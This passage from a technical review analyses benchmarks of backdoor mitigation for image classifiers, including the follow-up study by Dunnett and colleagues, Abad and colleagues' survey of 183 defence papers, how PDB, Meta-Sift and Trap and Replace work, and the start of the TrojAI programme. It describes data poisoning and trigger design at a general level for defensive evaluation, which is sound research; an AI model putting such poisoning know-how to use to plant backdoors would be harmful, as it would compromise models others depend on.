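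| Method | Accuracy lost (ARR) | ASR | RDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 65.8 / 58.5 / 56.9 |
| AWM | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.4 | 79.0 / 74.7 / 66.5 | 87.2 / 86.6 / 82.1 |
| RNP | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 71.1 / 80.6 / 80.6 | 90.2 / 93.3 / 89.6 |
| IMS | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
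| FT-SAM | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 23.5 / 11.6 / 4.5 | 1.9 / 2.0 / 2.3 | 57.7 / 42.1 / 37.1 |

IMS beats Fine-Pruning on ASR and RDR at every amount of data, so the 2024 finding about pruning no longer holds for those two measures. The follow-up calls the extra loss of clean accuracy marginal. That is hard to accept, because the median loss with two images per class is 17.3% for IMS and 3.2% for Fine-Pruning.

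### The amount of clean data

Dunnett and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods depend heavily on the amount of clean data, while most pruning methods do not. The follow-up's medians support the finding about fine-tuning. Cutting the clean data from 100 pictures per class to two raises the accuracy loss by 19 percentage points for both FT-SAM and SAU. The benchmark describes SAU as less affected than the other fine-tuning methods, but in these figures only its RDR is less affected.

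The second half needs qualifying. ANP loses no clean accuracy at any amount of data, but its median ASR rises from 16.7% to 51.4%. RNP is stable mainly because it has little effect at any amount, and its figures are close to those of an unrepaired model.

Fine-Pruning has a lower ASR with ten pictures per class than with 100, but it also loses more accuracy. Retraining on the smaller set may have damaged the whole model more, including the backdoor.

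### Attacks, networks, datasets and poisoning ratios

Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove. Most methods' results varied widely from one attack to another. BNP, for instance, did well against BppAttack but had the worst results of any method against Blended. Even against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, every method the study examines closely had very uneven results, except FT-SAM and SAU. Those two were steadier overall, though SAU was weaker against SSBA and WaNet, and FT-SAM against Blended and SSBA.

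Image-dependent triggers were easier to remove on the whole than fixed ones. Dunnett and colleagues note that NPD, PBE and SAU were designed for such triggers. But SSBA is also image-dependent, and it is one of the two hardest attacks to remove. SSBA only requires the attacker to alter the data, while the other three image-dependent attacks (Input-Aware, BppAttack and WaNet) require control of the training. Those three may therefore be easier to remove more because of how they train the model than because the trigger changes from picture to picture.

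BackdoorBench's default settings, which Dunnett and colleagues used, are also flawed for these three attacks. Training normally ends with a much lower learning rate, which improves accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that the default schedules for the three attacks first lower the rate at epoch 100, when training on CIFAR-10 stops. The models are therefore under-trained, and fine-tuning can raise their accuracy for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

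To show this, Xu and colleagues trained models with the WaNet settings but almost no poisoned pictures, so the models had no working backdoor. Plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of these models by an average of 1.84 percentage points. When the models were trained on a normal schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points. The audit covers code from July 2025, but the 2022 BackdoorBench paper already lists the faulty schedule for WaNet and Input-Aware. The accuracy losses that Dunnett and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 are therefore probably too low for these attacks.

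Under-training does not obviously explain why the backdoors were easier to remove. When Xu and colleagues trained BadNets models on the faulty schedule, the three methods removed the backdoor in only 15 of 33 cases, compared with 33 of 33 on the normal schedule.

**Networks.** SAU was the most consistent method across the four networks. CLP lost much more clean accuracy on EfficientNet than on the other three, and ANP and NPD left a higher ASR on MobileNet. FT-SAM's medians were fairly stable, but more backdoors survived on the networks where it had fewer large losses of accuracy.

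All four networks are convolutional, but the follow-up also tested IMS on a vision transformer trained on GTSRB with 10% of the data poisoned. The median ASR was at most 6.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for BppAttack, but between 67.3% and 73.4% for Input-Aware. These three attacks on one dataset are limited evidence, but they show that pruning can work on a transformer.

**Datasets.** For most of the methods that Dunnett and colleagues examine closely, RDR was worse on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 and worse again on Tiny ImageNet. The exceptions were CLP and SAU. The ASR left by ANP, NPD, FT-SAM and SAU rose with what the study calls dataset complexity. This must refer to the number of classes, because networks classify GTSRB more accurately than CIFAR-10.

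BackdoorBench found the same pattern in recovery, but its measure did not adjust for the low accuracy of Tiny ImageNet models before the attack. This study uses RDR, which divides by the original accuracy, and gives every dataset the same number of clean pictures per class. Its results are therefore better evidence that true labels are harder to recover when there are more classes, although image size and training still differ between the datasets.

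Mitigation can work less well on larger pictures. The follow-up tested IMS with MobileNet on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For BppAttack and Input-Aware, the results closely matched those on the smaller datasets. For BadNets with ten clean pictures per class, the median ASR was 90.1% on ImageNette and no more than 14.3% on the other three datasets. The follow-up nevertheless concludes that the ImageNette results closely match the others.

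The poisoning ratio made little difference to most methods, though FT-SAM left a noticeably higher ASR when the attacker had poisoned less of the data. In BackdoorBench, some repairs worked much better at a ratio of 10% than at 5%, mainly plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse. The two results may not conflict, because only NAD is also among the eight methods that Dunnett and colleagues discuss here. Their box plots also pool all attacks, networks, datasets and amounts of clean data, which could easily hide a large change for a few attacks.

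### Why true labels do not come back

Even FT-SAM and SAU often failed to restore the right answers. High ASR and low clean accuracy both limit recovery, but Dunnett and colleagues found that RDR was often worse than expected from these limits.

For a model that began with 93% clean accuracy, SAU's medians with 100 clean pictures per class would mean about 89% clean accuracy afterwards and an ASR of 2.3%. But the model would classify only about 58% of triggered pictures correctly, and would put roughly 39% in a class that is neither the true one nor the attacker's. With FT-SAM's medians, it would classify about 79% correctly. These medians are taken over many runs and may not describe any single model.

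Part of the reason is that researchers have seldom tried to improve recovery. Of the papers surveyed, only the one that introduced SAU measured recovery. SAU's training objective penalises one wrong answer instead of rewarding the right one, which is consistent with its very low ASR and mediocre recovery.

Some of the shortfall may come from the trigger itself rather than the backdoor. RDR uses the original accuracy on clean pictures as the ideal, but a trigger alters the picture, which can cause errors even in a model without a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' Swedish-sign test, the trigger lowered such a model's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A trigger that covers the whole picture could lower it more. The benchmark includes no models without a backdoor, so it can't measure this effect.

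### Defenders cannot tune for attack success

Most of these methods require choosing settings, such as a pruning threshold or the weight of a penalty. The usual approach in machine learning is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Dunnett and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work for backdoor repair.

More importantly, a defender can measure only clean accuracy, because ASR and RDR require pictures with the trigger. Tuning can therefore reduce the damage to the normal task, but it can't show whether the backdoor is gone.

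Held-out pictures also have to come from the clean repair data. With two pictures per class on CIFAR-10, a defender has 20 pictures. Setting half aside leaves ten for the repair and ten for checking it, so each error in the check changes the measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

The follow-up's tests of λ, the weight of a penalty in IMS, show how badly clean accuracy can mislead. The tests used a ResNet on GTSRB with 10% of the data poisoned and ten clean pictures per class. The table shows the results, in percent, for five of the eight λ values tested.

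| λ | Input-Aware: ASR | Input-Aware: accuracy lost | WaNet: ASR | WaNet: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 (default) | 1.1 | 4.7 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 52.1 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 87.9 | 6.5 | 41.8 | 0.0 |
| 75 | 86.3 | 2.5 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

For Input-Aware, raising λ from 10 to 15 brings back half of the backdoor but changes the accuracy loss by less than one percentage point. A defender who picked the value with the smallest accuracy loss would choose 75 and keep a backdoor that works 86.3% of the time. For WaNet, the accuracy loss is the same at every value, so it cannot be used to choose λ. No single value is best for both attacks, because 15 is the best for WaNet but fails against Input-Aware.

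Some recent papers try to work within this limit. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which repairs models that handle both pictures and text, recommends removing as much as possible without a noticeable drop in performance on clean data. Fine-Pruning's stopping rule is similar. It uses the drop in accuracy to decide when to stop, which works if a stronger repair removes more of the backdoor and also lowers accuracy more. With IMS and Input-Aware, the accuracy loss and the ASR rose together between 10 and 20, so the rule would be misleading. *RePAIR* (2026), on models that label every region of a picture, instead uses the same settings for all attacks and does not choose them using the measured ASR.

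Other evaluations rely on information that no defender has. *NT-ML* (2025) identifies its best settings using the defence effectiveness rate, which includes the fall in ASR. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in BackdoorBench's code for ANP, which picks the pruning threshold using the ASR on test pictures. They replaced this with a rule that does not use the ASR and ran ANP on models without a working backdoor. The accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 percentage points for models trained with the BadNets settings, and from 1.78 to 6.79 for WaNet. Dunnett and colleagues list a permitted accuracy drop of 10% as ANP's stopping point, so their runs may not have had the same advantage. If they did, their ANP results are too favourable.

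### Overfitting and assumptions about the trigger

Dunnett and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning methods lose accuracy because they overfit, fitting a handful of clean pictures too closely and doing worse on all others. Xu and colleagues provide good support for this. They tested Fine-Pruning on models without a backdoor, so any loss of accuracy must have come from the repair procedure itself. Accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

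Overfitting does not explain why backdoors survive. When the number of clean pictures per class is cut from 100 to two, FT-SAM's median ASR rises only from 3.3% to 4.6%, and SAU's falls slightly. With less data, these methods lose clean accuracy and recovery instead.

The proposed remedy is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. This might preserve accuracy, but it could also leave the backdoor in place, since defences such as D3 work by moving the weights further than plain fine-tuning does. The limit would have to allow the changes that remove the backdoor, and a defender without the trigger does not know which those are.

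The study's third explanation is that methods rely on observations that hold only in the settings where researchers first made them. Eight of the 18 surveyed methods search for a change to the picture that imitates the trigger, and each has to assume something about the trigger's form:

- Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that cover few pixels, but it did not do noticeably better against small patches than methods without that assumption.
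- AWM, NPD, PBE, I-BAU and SAU limit the overall size of the change, which should suit faint triggers spread over the whole picture. Blended and SSBA have such triggers and were still the hardest to remove.
- AWM and I-BAU look for one change that works on every picture, and both did poorly.

The evidence on small patches is limited because Neural Cleanse was the only method of its kind tested, and it ran on only one dataset. The methods also differ in many ways besides their assumptions about the trigger, and no experiment in the study changes only that assumption. But FT-SAM's success shows that a good repair does not need a model of the trigger.

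Dunnett and colleagues credit SAU's low ASR to the way it filters candidate triggers by comparing the repaired model with the original. But their settings table lists λ₂ = 0 for SAU, and in the survey's formula λ₂ weights the term that makes this comparison. Taken literally, the table means SAU ran without that term. However, the table also lists λ₁ twice, so its labels may differ from the formula's.

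### Whether the benchmark was fair to newer methods

Two-thirds of the runs used ten or fewer clean pictures per class, far fewer than many of the original papers assumed, and this affects the overall medians. The amount of clean data matters a great deal for FT-SAM, which beats Fine-Pruning on all three measures in the follow-up when it has 100 pictures per class. But scarce data does not explain the weak results for pruning, since ANP, AWM and RNP still have a higher ASR and RDR than Fine-Pruning with 100 pictures per class.

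The default settings raise a more serious objection. The study runs BNP and CLP with a cut-off of three standard deviations on every dataset and network. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced both methods, used higher cut-offs on Tiny ImageNet and found that CLP needs a much higher one on VGG-16. A cut-off that is too low prunes too many filters, which could account for some of CLP's large accuracy losses. RNP may have the opposite problem. Its first step damages the model on purpose, and the study apparently ends that step at 10% accuracy on every dataset. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, so much of the normal task may survive there. FST had a different setting for each dataset.

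FT-SAM and SAU may also have had an advantage because they come from Baoyuan Wu's group, which built BackdoorBench, so their default settings suit its attacks and networks. Dunnett and colleagues had to add AWM, RNP, MM-BD, FST and PBE from other code, and none of these five beat its baseline. Coming from Wu's group was not enough by itself, since NPD does too and did not beat Fine-Pruning. Dunnett and colleagues did not test a method of their own, although the group had already developed one in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024).

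There is still a good case for using default settings. Abad and colleagues recommend either comparing methods at their defaults or tuning them all with equal effort, and this study mostly does the former. A defender who cannot measure the ASR also has little choice but to use the published settings. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of how well these methods work when downloaded and run, but a weaker test of the ideas behind them.

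AWM is the clearest example of the difference. With one clean picture per class on CIFAR-10, Chai and Chen used it to remove nearly all of the backdoor, but accuracy fell sharply. In the follow-up, which used two pictures per class and a wider range of datasets and networks, AWM's median attack success rate was 79.0% and its median accuracy loss was zero. Since AWM removed so much in the first study and almost nothing in the follow-up, its follow-up settings were probably too weak for most of the models.

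## A review of 183 defence papers with new tests up to ImageNet scale

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues posted a study that reviews how researchers test the backdoor defences they propose, and also tests defences on the full ImageNet-1K. BackdoorBench and the mitigation study by Dunnett and colleagues test defences on datasets no larger than Tiny ImageNet.

### How researchers test new defences

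The review covers 183 papers from nine conferences, four on computer security and five on AI. About 60% of the defences act after training. A typical paper uses three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. It compares its method with five or six others, though a few papers make no comparisons.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The paper's conclusion says that 73% used *only* these two datasets, but that cannot be right if most papers use three datasets. ResNets are the most common networks, and BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. Abad and colleagues list SIG as the newest of the five most-used attacks and date it to 2021, but Barni and colleagues introduced it in 2019. ABL, from 2021, is the newest of the five defences that papers most often compare against. A new defence can therefore outperform all the usual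 baselines without being compared with a recent one.

About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The share is 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only nine papers measure how stealthy their attacks are, and about 5% report running time.

About 80% of the papers at security conferences report an attack success rate (ASR) and 39% report clean accuracy. At AI conferences, the shares are 65% and 48%. At least two in five of the security papers therefore report ASR without clean accuracy, so a defence could appear perfect in them even if it ruined the model. Most papers also do not report how their defence affects a model without a backdoor, although a defender often cannot know whether a model has one.

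Besides image classifiers, these percentages cover defences for language models, graph networks and federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is incomplete because it covers nine conferences and no journals. Two well-known defences, Fine-Pruning and STRIP, appeared at other conferences.

### How PDB, Meta-Sift and Trap and Replace work

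Three of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested differ from the methods in the earlier benchmarks. All three are for a defender who has a possibly poisoned dataset and controls the training.

PDB, short for Proactive Defensive Backdoor, plants a second backdoor that overrides the attacker's. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, start from a small set of clean pictures. They stamp their own trigger on a copy of each one and move its label up by one class, with the last class becoming the first:

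new label = (true label + 1) mod K

Here K is the number of classes. The model then trains on the suspect data and the stamped pictures together:

minimise over θ: Σ L(x, y; θ) over the suspect data + Σ [λ₁ × L(x, y; θ) + λ₂ × L(τ(x), y; θ)] over the stamped pictures

In the second sum, y is the new label and τ(x) is an altered copy of the stamped picture. This copy helps strengthen the defender's backdoor. When the model is in use, the defender stamps every incoming picture and lowers the predicted class by one. For example, the model labels an ordinary picture of class 3 as 4, which the defender reads as 3.

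The defender's trigger uses pixel values outside the ordinary range (0 to 1, for example). A normal picture file can't contain such values, so the attacker should not be able to copy the trigger. But the attacker's backdoor is still in the model, and it still works on any picture without the defender's trigger.

Shifting the model's outputs down by one class also makes PDB's ASR hard to interpret. Suppose the attacker's target is class 5. If the attacker's trigger overrides the defender's, the model outputs 5, which the defender shifts to 4. The attack then counts as a failure even though the answer is wrong. It counts as a success only if the two backdoors combine, with the attacker's trigger producing class 5 and the defender's raising it to 6. Recovery accuracy would distinguish correct answers from shifted wrong ones, but Abad and colleagues report only ASR and clean accuracy.

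Meta-Sift finds clean pictures for other defences to use. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, first showed how much these defences depend on their repair data being clean. On a GTSRB model with a BadNets backdoor, I-BAU left an ASR of 12.58% when all 1,000 repair pictures were clean and 81.82% when eight were poisoned. For Neural Cleanse, 30 poisoned pictures raised the ASR from 18.83% to 62.67%. Checking the pictures by eye is unreliable. People hired from data-labelling companies missed about 11% of the poisoned pictures when the attack had changed the labels, and over 86% when it had changed only the pictures.

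Meta-Sift relies on a model trained on clean pictures doing badly on poisoned ones. It looks for the split of the data that makes this difference as large as possible:

maximise over B: Σ L(x, y; θ_B) over the pictures outside B

Here B is the part of the data chosen for training, with the same number of pictures from each class, and θ_B is the set of parameters of a model trained on B. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats this with several models and randomly altered pictures, averages the weights and keeps the pictures with the highest average weights in each class. In Zeng and colleagues' main tests, none of the 1,000 pictures it selected were poisoned under any of the attacks.

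Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide the network into a large stem, which extracts features, and a small head, which turns them into a class. During training, they add a second head that has to rebuild the original picture from the stem's features:

minimise over all weights: classification loss + λ₁ × reconstruction loss

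The stem must keep ordinary visual detail to rebuild the picture, so it is less able to specialise in the trigger. The classification head does not have this constraint and learns the backdoor. The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on clean pictures. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the new head has only three layers, so a small clean set can be enough to train it.

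### Attacks that fail without any defence

The paper lists 16 defences, though it gives the number as 15 in some places. Three of them (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) are used only as detectors, so 13 have results for ASR and clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues ran the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The poisoning ratios are 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus 0% to measure the defences' effect on a clean model.

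The five attacks are BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that can mislead a model on many pictures. The table shows the average ASR without a defence, as a range over the four networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9–100% | 97.4–99.3% | 79.7–83.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 37.0–99.5% | 84.7–90.8% |
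| WaNet | 54.4–99.9% | 34.2–47.9% | 47.9–68.1% |
| AdvDoor | 2.7–5.9% | 95.8–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1–0.2% | 47.2–84.0% | 0.2–1.7% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so a low ASR against them on the other two datasets doesn't show that a defence works. Similarly, a defence that left WaNet with an ASR of 40% on CIFAR-100 might have had no effect.

Some of the attacks also noticeably reduced the models' clean accuracy. VGG-19 had a clean accuracy of 72.4% on CIFAR-100 without an attack, but averaged 54.4% with Blended and 51.7% with WaNet. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might have rejected those models.

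The higher poisoning ratios are unrealistic on datasets with many classes, because anyone who counted the pictures in each class would notice the imbalance. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class. If an attacker relabels 20% of the dataset as one target class, that class gains about 10,000 poisoned pictures and becomes more than 20 times as large as any other. On ImageNet-1K, the target class would gain about 250,000 poisoned pictures, compared with roughly 1,300 genuine ones.

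### MNIST and CIFAR-100

PDB and NAD, which trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy, best combined low ASR with high clean accuracy on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, PDB kept about 99% accuracy with an average ASR below 10%. The next table shows CIFAR-100 results for 12 of the 13 defences, averaged over attacks and networks. Incompatibility Clustering and Spectral Signatures filter the training data, while SCALE-UP and BaDExpert check incoming images. CBD, ReBack and AIBD act during training.

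| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDExpert | 82.4% | 80.1% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 60.5% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 69.2% | 63.9% | 55.9% | 95.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 46.5% | 41.4% | 95.3% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 55.5% | 48.6% | 84.3% |
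| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 48.4% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 40.6% | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.2% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| ReBack | 28.9% | 31.2% | 38.4% | 13.3% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 23.1% |

The first column is the most useful because few papers report it. Without an attack or a defence, the four networks average 79.9% accuracy. I-BAU, which trains the model to resist a single change that fools it on every picture, halves this even when there is no backdoor to remove. ABL, which is missing from the table, loses no accuracy without an attack but falls to 17.9% when 20% of the data is poisoned.

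PDB and NAD performed better than the other defences, but still poorly. They lose 8 and 12 percentage points of accuracy on clean models, and between a fifth and a third of attacks still succeed. They did much better against patches and blended images, with an ASR of 1% or less and a clean accuracy of 60% to 70%, so most of the remaining ASR must come from the other attacks. For PDB, some of it plausibly comes from Narcissus, whose trigger imitates real features of the target class. The model could recognise those features and then move the answer up by one class, as it does for any stamped picture. The defender would then reverse the shift and get the attacker's target.

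NAD's good result is surprising, because in BackdoorBench it left most backdoors working and hardly changed clean accuracy. Here it lowers accuracy considerably even without an attack. Abad and colleagues probably ran it at settings that change the weights more, which would damage both the backdoor and performance on the normal task.

Trap and Replace's results varied a lot between networks. On DenseNet-121 it left an ASR of about 7% with 63% clean accuracy, but on the vision transformer the ASR was about 51%. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence is tuned to convolutional networks. It did best of all against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of 53%.

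Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning ratio rises. Their averages support this for the four filtering methods but not for PDB, NAD or Trap and Replace, which all have a lower ASR at 20% than at 0.5%. The mix of attacks may explain part of this drop, because Narcissus can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100 and so can raise the averages only at the two lowest ratios. With the filters, ASR may rise simply because Blended and WaNet need enough poisoned images to work, and it would rise in the same way without any defence.

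The study's ASR measure may also be unfair to filters. Abad and colleagues attribute the high ASR of SCALE-UP and Spectral Signatures to the backdoor staying active on images that are not filtered out. If they measure ASR only on those images, an input filter that caught 99 of 100 triggered images would still have an ASR of 100% if the remaining one succeeded.

Meta-Sift usually outputs 1,000 pictures, which is only ten per class on CIFAR-100, so a network trained from scratch on them would be expected to do very badly. Its ASR probably rises because it picks the same number of pictures from every class, and at higher poisoning ratios few of the pictures in the target class are clean. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the attacker had poisoned at most a third of the target class. On CIFAR-100, a ratio of 0.5% already reaches that level, 1% poisons half of the class, and 20% poisons about 96%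 of it.

### ImageNet-1K

On ImageNet-1K, undefended models under the three working attacks average 71% clean accuracy and an ASR of 74%. The table shows the ten defences that produced results.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDExpert | 78.7% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta-Sift | 70.9% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
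| CBD | 31.2% | 30.5% | 58.9% |
| SCALE-UP | 20.2% | 19.0% | 87.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 14.7% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.1% | 15.5% | 97.7% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| ReBack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 57.1% |

Only Meta-Sift combines a near-zero ASR with a usable model. Its clean accuracy is about 66% to 80%, depending on the network, and its ASR is at most about 1%. Abad and colleagues conclude that it is the only defence that scales.

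That conclusion is doubtful. The usual 1,000 pictures would be one per class on ImageNet-1K, and no ordinary network learns to classify 71% of ImageNet correctly from one example per class. Even a much larger selection should reduce accuracy somewhat, yet Meta-Sift's average accuracy matches that of the undefended models. Meta-Sift also keeps the ASR at 1.4% when 20% of the data is poisoned, although more than 99% of the target class would then be poisoned. Its ASR was 68.3% on CIFAR-100, where a smaller share of the target class was poisoned.

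The most likely explanation is that the ImageNet networks started from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet pictures, and that training on the selected subset changed them very little. A model that never learned from the poisoned data has no backdoor, whichever pictures Meta-Sift selects. This is an inference from the numbers. Abad and colleagues said they would release their code once the paper was accepted, and checking it could settle the question. Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on three random ImageNet subsets of ten classes each, rather than on the whole dataset, to limit computation. At the speed they report, 100 such subsets would take about 17 hours.

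The ASR figures for NAD and ReBack are meaningless. Their accuracy of 0.1% is what a model gets on 1,000 equally sized classes if it assigns every image to the same class. Its ASR is then 100% if that class is the target and 0% if it isn't. NAD's average ASR is 50.0% even without an attack, as it would be if half of the models assigned every image to the target class. ReBack's 57.1% would fit the same pattern, since it equals four out of seven.

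Some of these failures probably come from the training set-up. When no pictures were poisoned, filtering the data with Spectral Signatures reduced accuracy from about 69% to 0.1%. Filtering should not do this, so the training most likely failed. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which its developers often chose for small pictures and few classes. They call this the only fair and realistic option, but accept that it probably underestimates several defences.

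Trap and Replace has a more basic difficulty with many classes because its new head has to learn every class from the clean set alone, and it has fewer pictures of each class as the number of classes grows. Its loss of accuracy on clean models rises from about 25 percentage points on CIFAR-100 to about 55 on ImageNet-1K, which fits this explanation.

PDB, AIBD and Incompatibility Clustering did not finish within ten hours, so they have no ImageNet results. Abad and colleagues write that PDB completely fails on ImageNet-1K, but its performance there is unknown. They attribute the three time-outs to clustering and repeated optimisation, although PDB does no clustering. It is a normal training run with some extra pictures, and training a large network on over a million pictures can easily take more than ten hours.

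### A score for consistency across datasets

Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defence's ASR depends on the dataset. For each combination of settings, they take the ASR on every dataset, calculate the mean and average the distances from it:

MADS = average over settings of [Σ |ASR on dataset i − mean ASR| / number of datasets]

A lower score means a more consistent ASR, but not necessarily a better defence. A defence that left an ASR of 2% on MNIST, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 40% on ImageNet-1K would have a mean of 14.7% and a score of 16.9. One that left the ASR at 100% everywhere would score a perfect 0, as would one that damaged every model so badly that the model never predicted the target class.

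The three best defences by this score are Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking is misleading, because the first two destroy clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K and PDB has no results there. They overstate the case against Trap and Replace, whose accuracy was 12% to 15%, but a model that inaccurate is still useless.

MADS also depends on how well the attacks work without a defence. With DenseNet-121, AdvDoor's undefended ASR is 4.65% on MNIST, 99.96% on CIFAR-100 and 0.02% on ImageNet-1K. Using no defence would therefore score 43.4, close to the worst possible score of 44.4 for three datasets. For BadNets on the same network, it would score 8.8. A fairer version would compare how much of the original ASR each defence removes, and would leave out models that no longer work.

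### Repeated runs, detection and computing time

Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times to see how much results vary by chance. They used BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied strongly for more than half of them.

This matters for the rest of the study, which seems to use one run per setting. A full grid of 13 defences, three datasets and four networks, with four attacks at five ratios and Narcissus at three, would take 3,588 runs. The paper reports a little over 3,000 experiments, too few for systematic repeats. Small differences between defences, such as those between PDB and NAD on CIFAR-100, are therefore not reliable.

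In the separate test on ten poisoned models, the three detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several networks but missed Narcissus. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The description of the test doesn't mention any clean models, and if there were none, a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. Failed runs, repeats and preparation added to that total. The study used up the annual allowance of two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet runs hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Some defences ran much faster or slower on clean models than on backdoored ones, while Spectral Signatures, ReBack and CBD took about as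 long on both.

### Recommendations

Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations for testing defences. The most important are to:

- choose datasets, networks and attacks that differ in kind, instead of adding more of the same
- include simple attacks as well as adaptive ones, since a defence that handles a hard attack can still fail on an easy one
- report clean accuracy when the defence runs on a model without a backdoor
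- report running time next to the time for ordinary training on the same hardware
- repeat each experiment and give the spread of the results

The paper's own data support the second point. Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets, the simplest attack in the study, with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. But none of the five attacks adapts to the defence it faces, so the experiments do not test how any of the 13 methods would perform against an attacker who knows which defence is in use.

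The recommendations omit recovery accuracy, which is significant given how PDB shifts its answers. Following them would also take more resources per paper, and few research groups have enough for a study of this size. Abad and colleagues therefore propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report, so that researchers can compare a defence with earlier ones without rerunning them all.

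## The US government's TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a US government research programme, scored defences on models that the defences' developers had never seen. The academic benchmarks, by contrast, run published defences against published attacks, so anyone developing a new method can try it on the same attacks first. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover mitigation as well as detection. The last research teams finished in December 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the tests and results, and uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

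Four teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, developed the defences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the image models and ran the tests.

### Tests on hidden models

TrojAI assumed outsourced training, so the defender started from a finished model. For each round, NIST published a training set of models and kept a test set and a holdout set on its own machines. It withheld the test models so that teams could not study each one by hand instead of building an automatic detector. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the test models without a network connection. The score appeared on a public leaderboard. Researchers outside the programme could also enter.

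Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could fit their detectors to the test set indirectly by keeping whatever changes raised the score. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

### How NIST built the image models

TrojAI ran five detection rounds for image classification between June 2020 and September 2022. In the early rounds, NIST made the training pictures by placing an object such as a traffic sign on a photograph of a street. It planted the backdoors by poisoning the training data and changing the labels of the poisoned pictures. The trigger was either a coloured polygon or a photo filter that changed the colours of the whole picture. Some triggers worked only in a certain position or colour, and a model could have up to four triggers.

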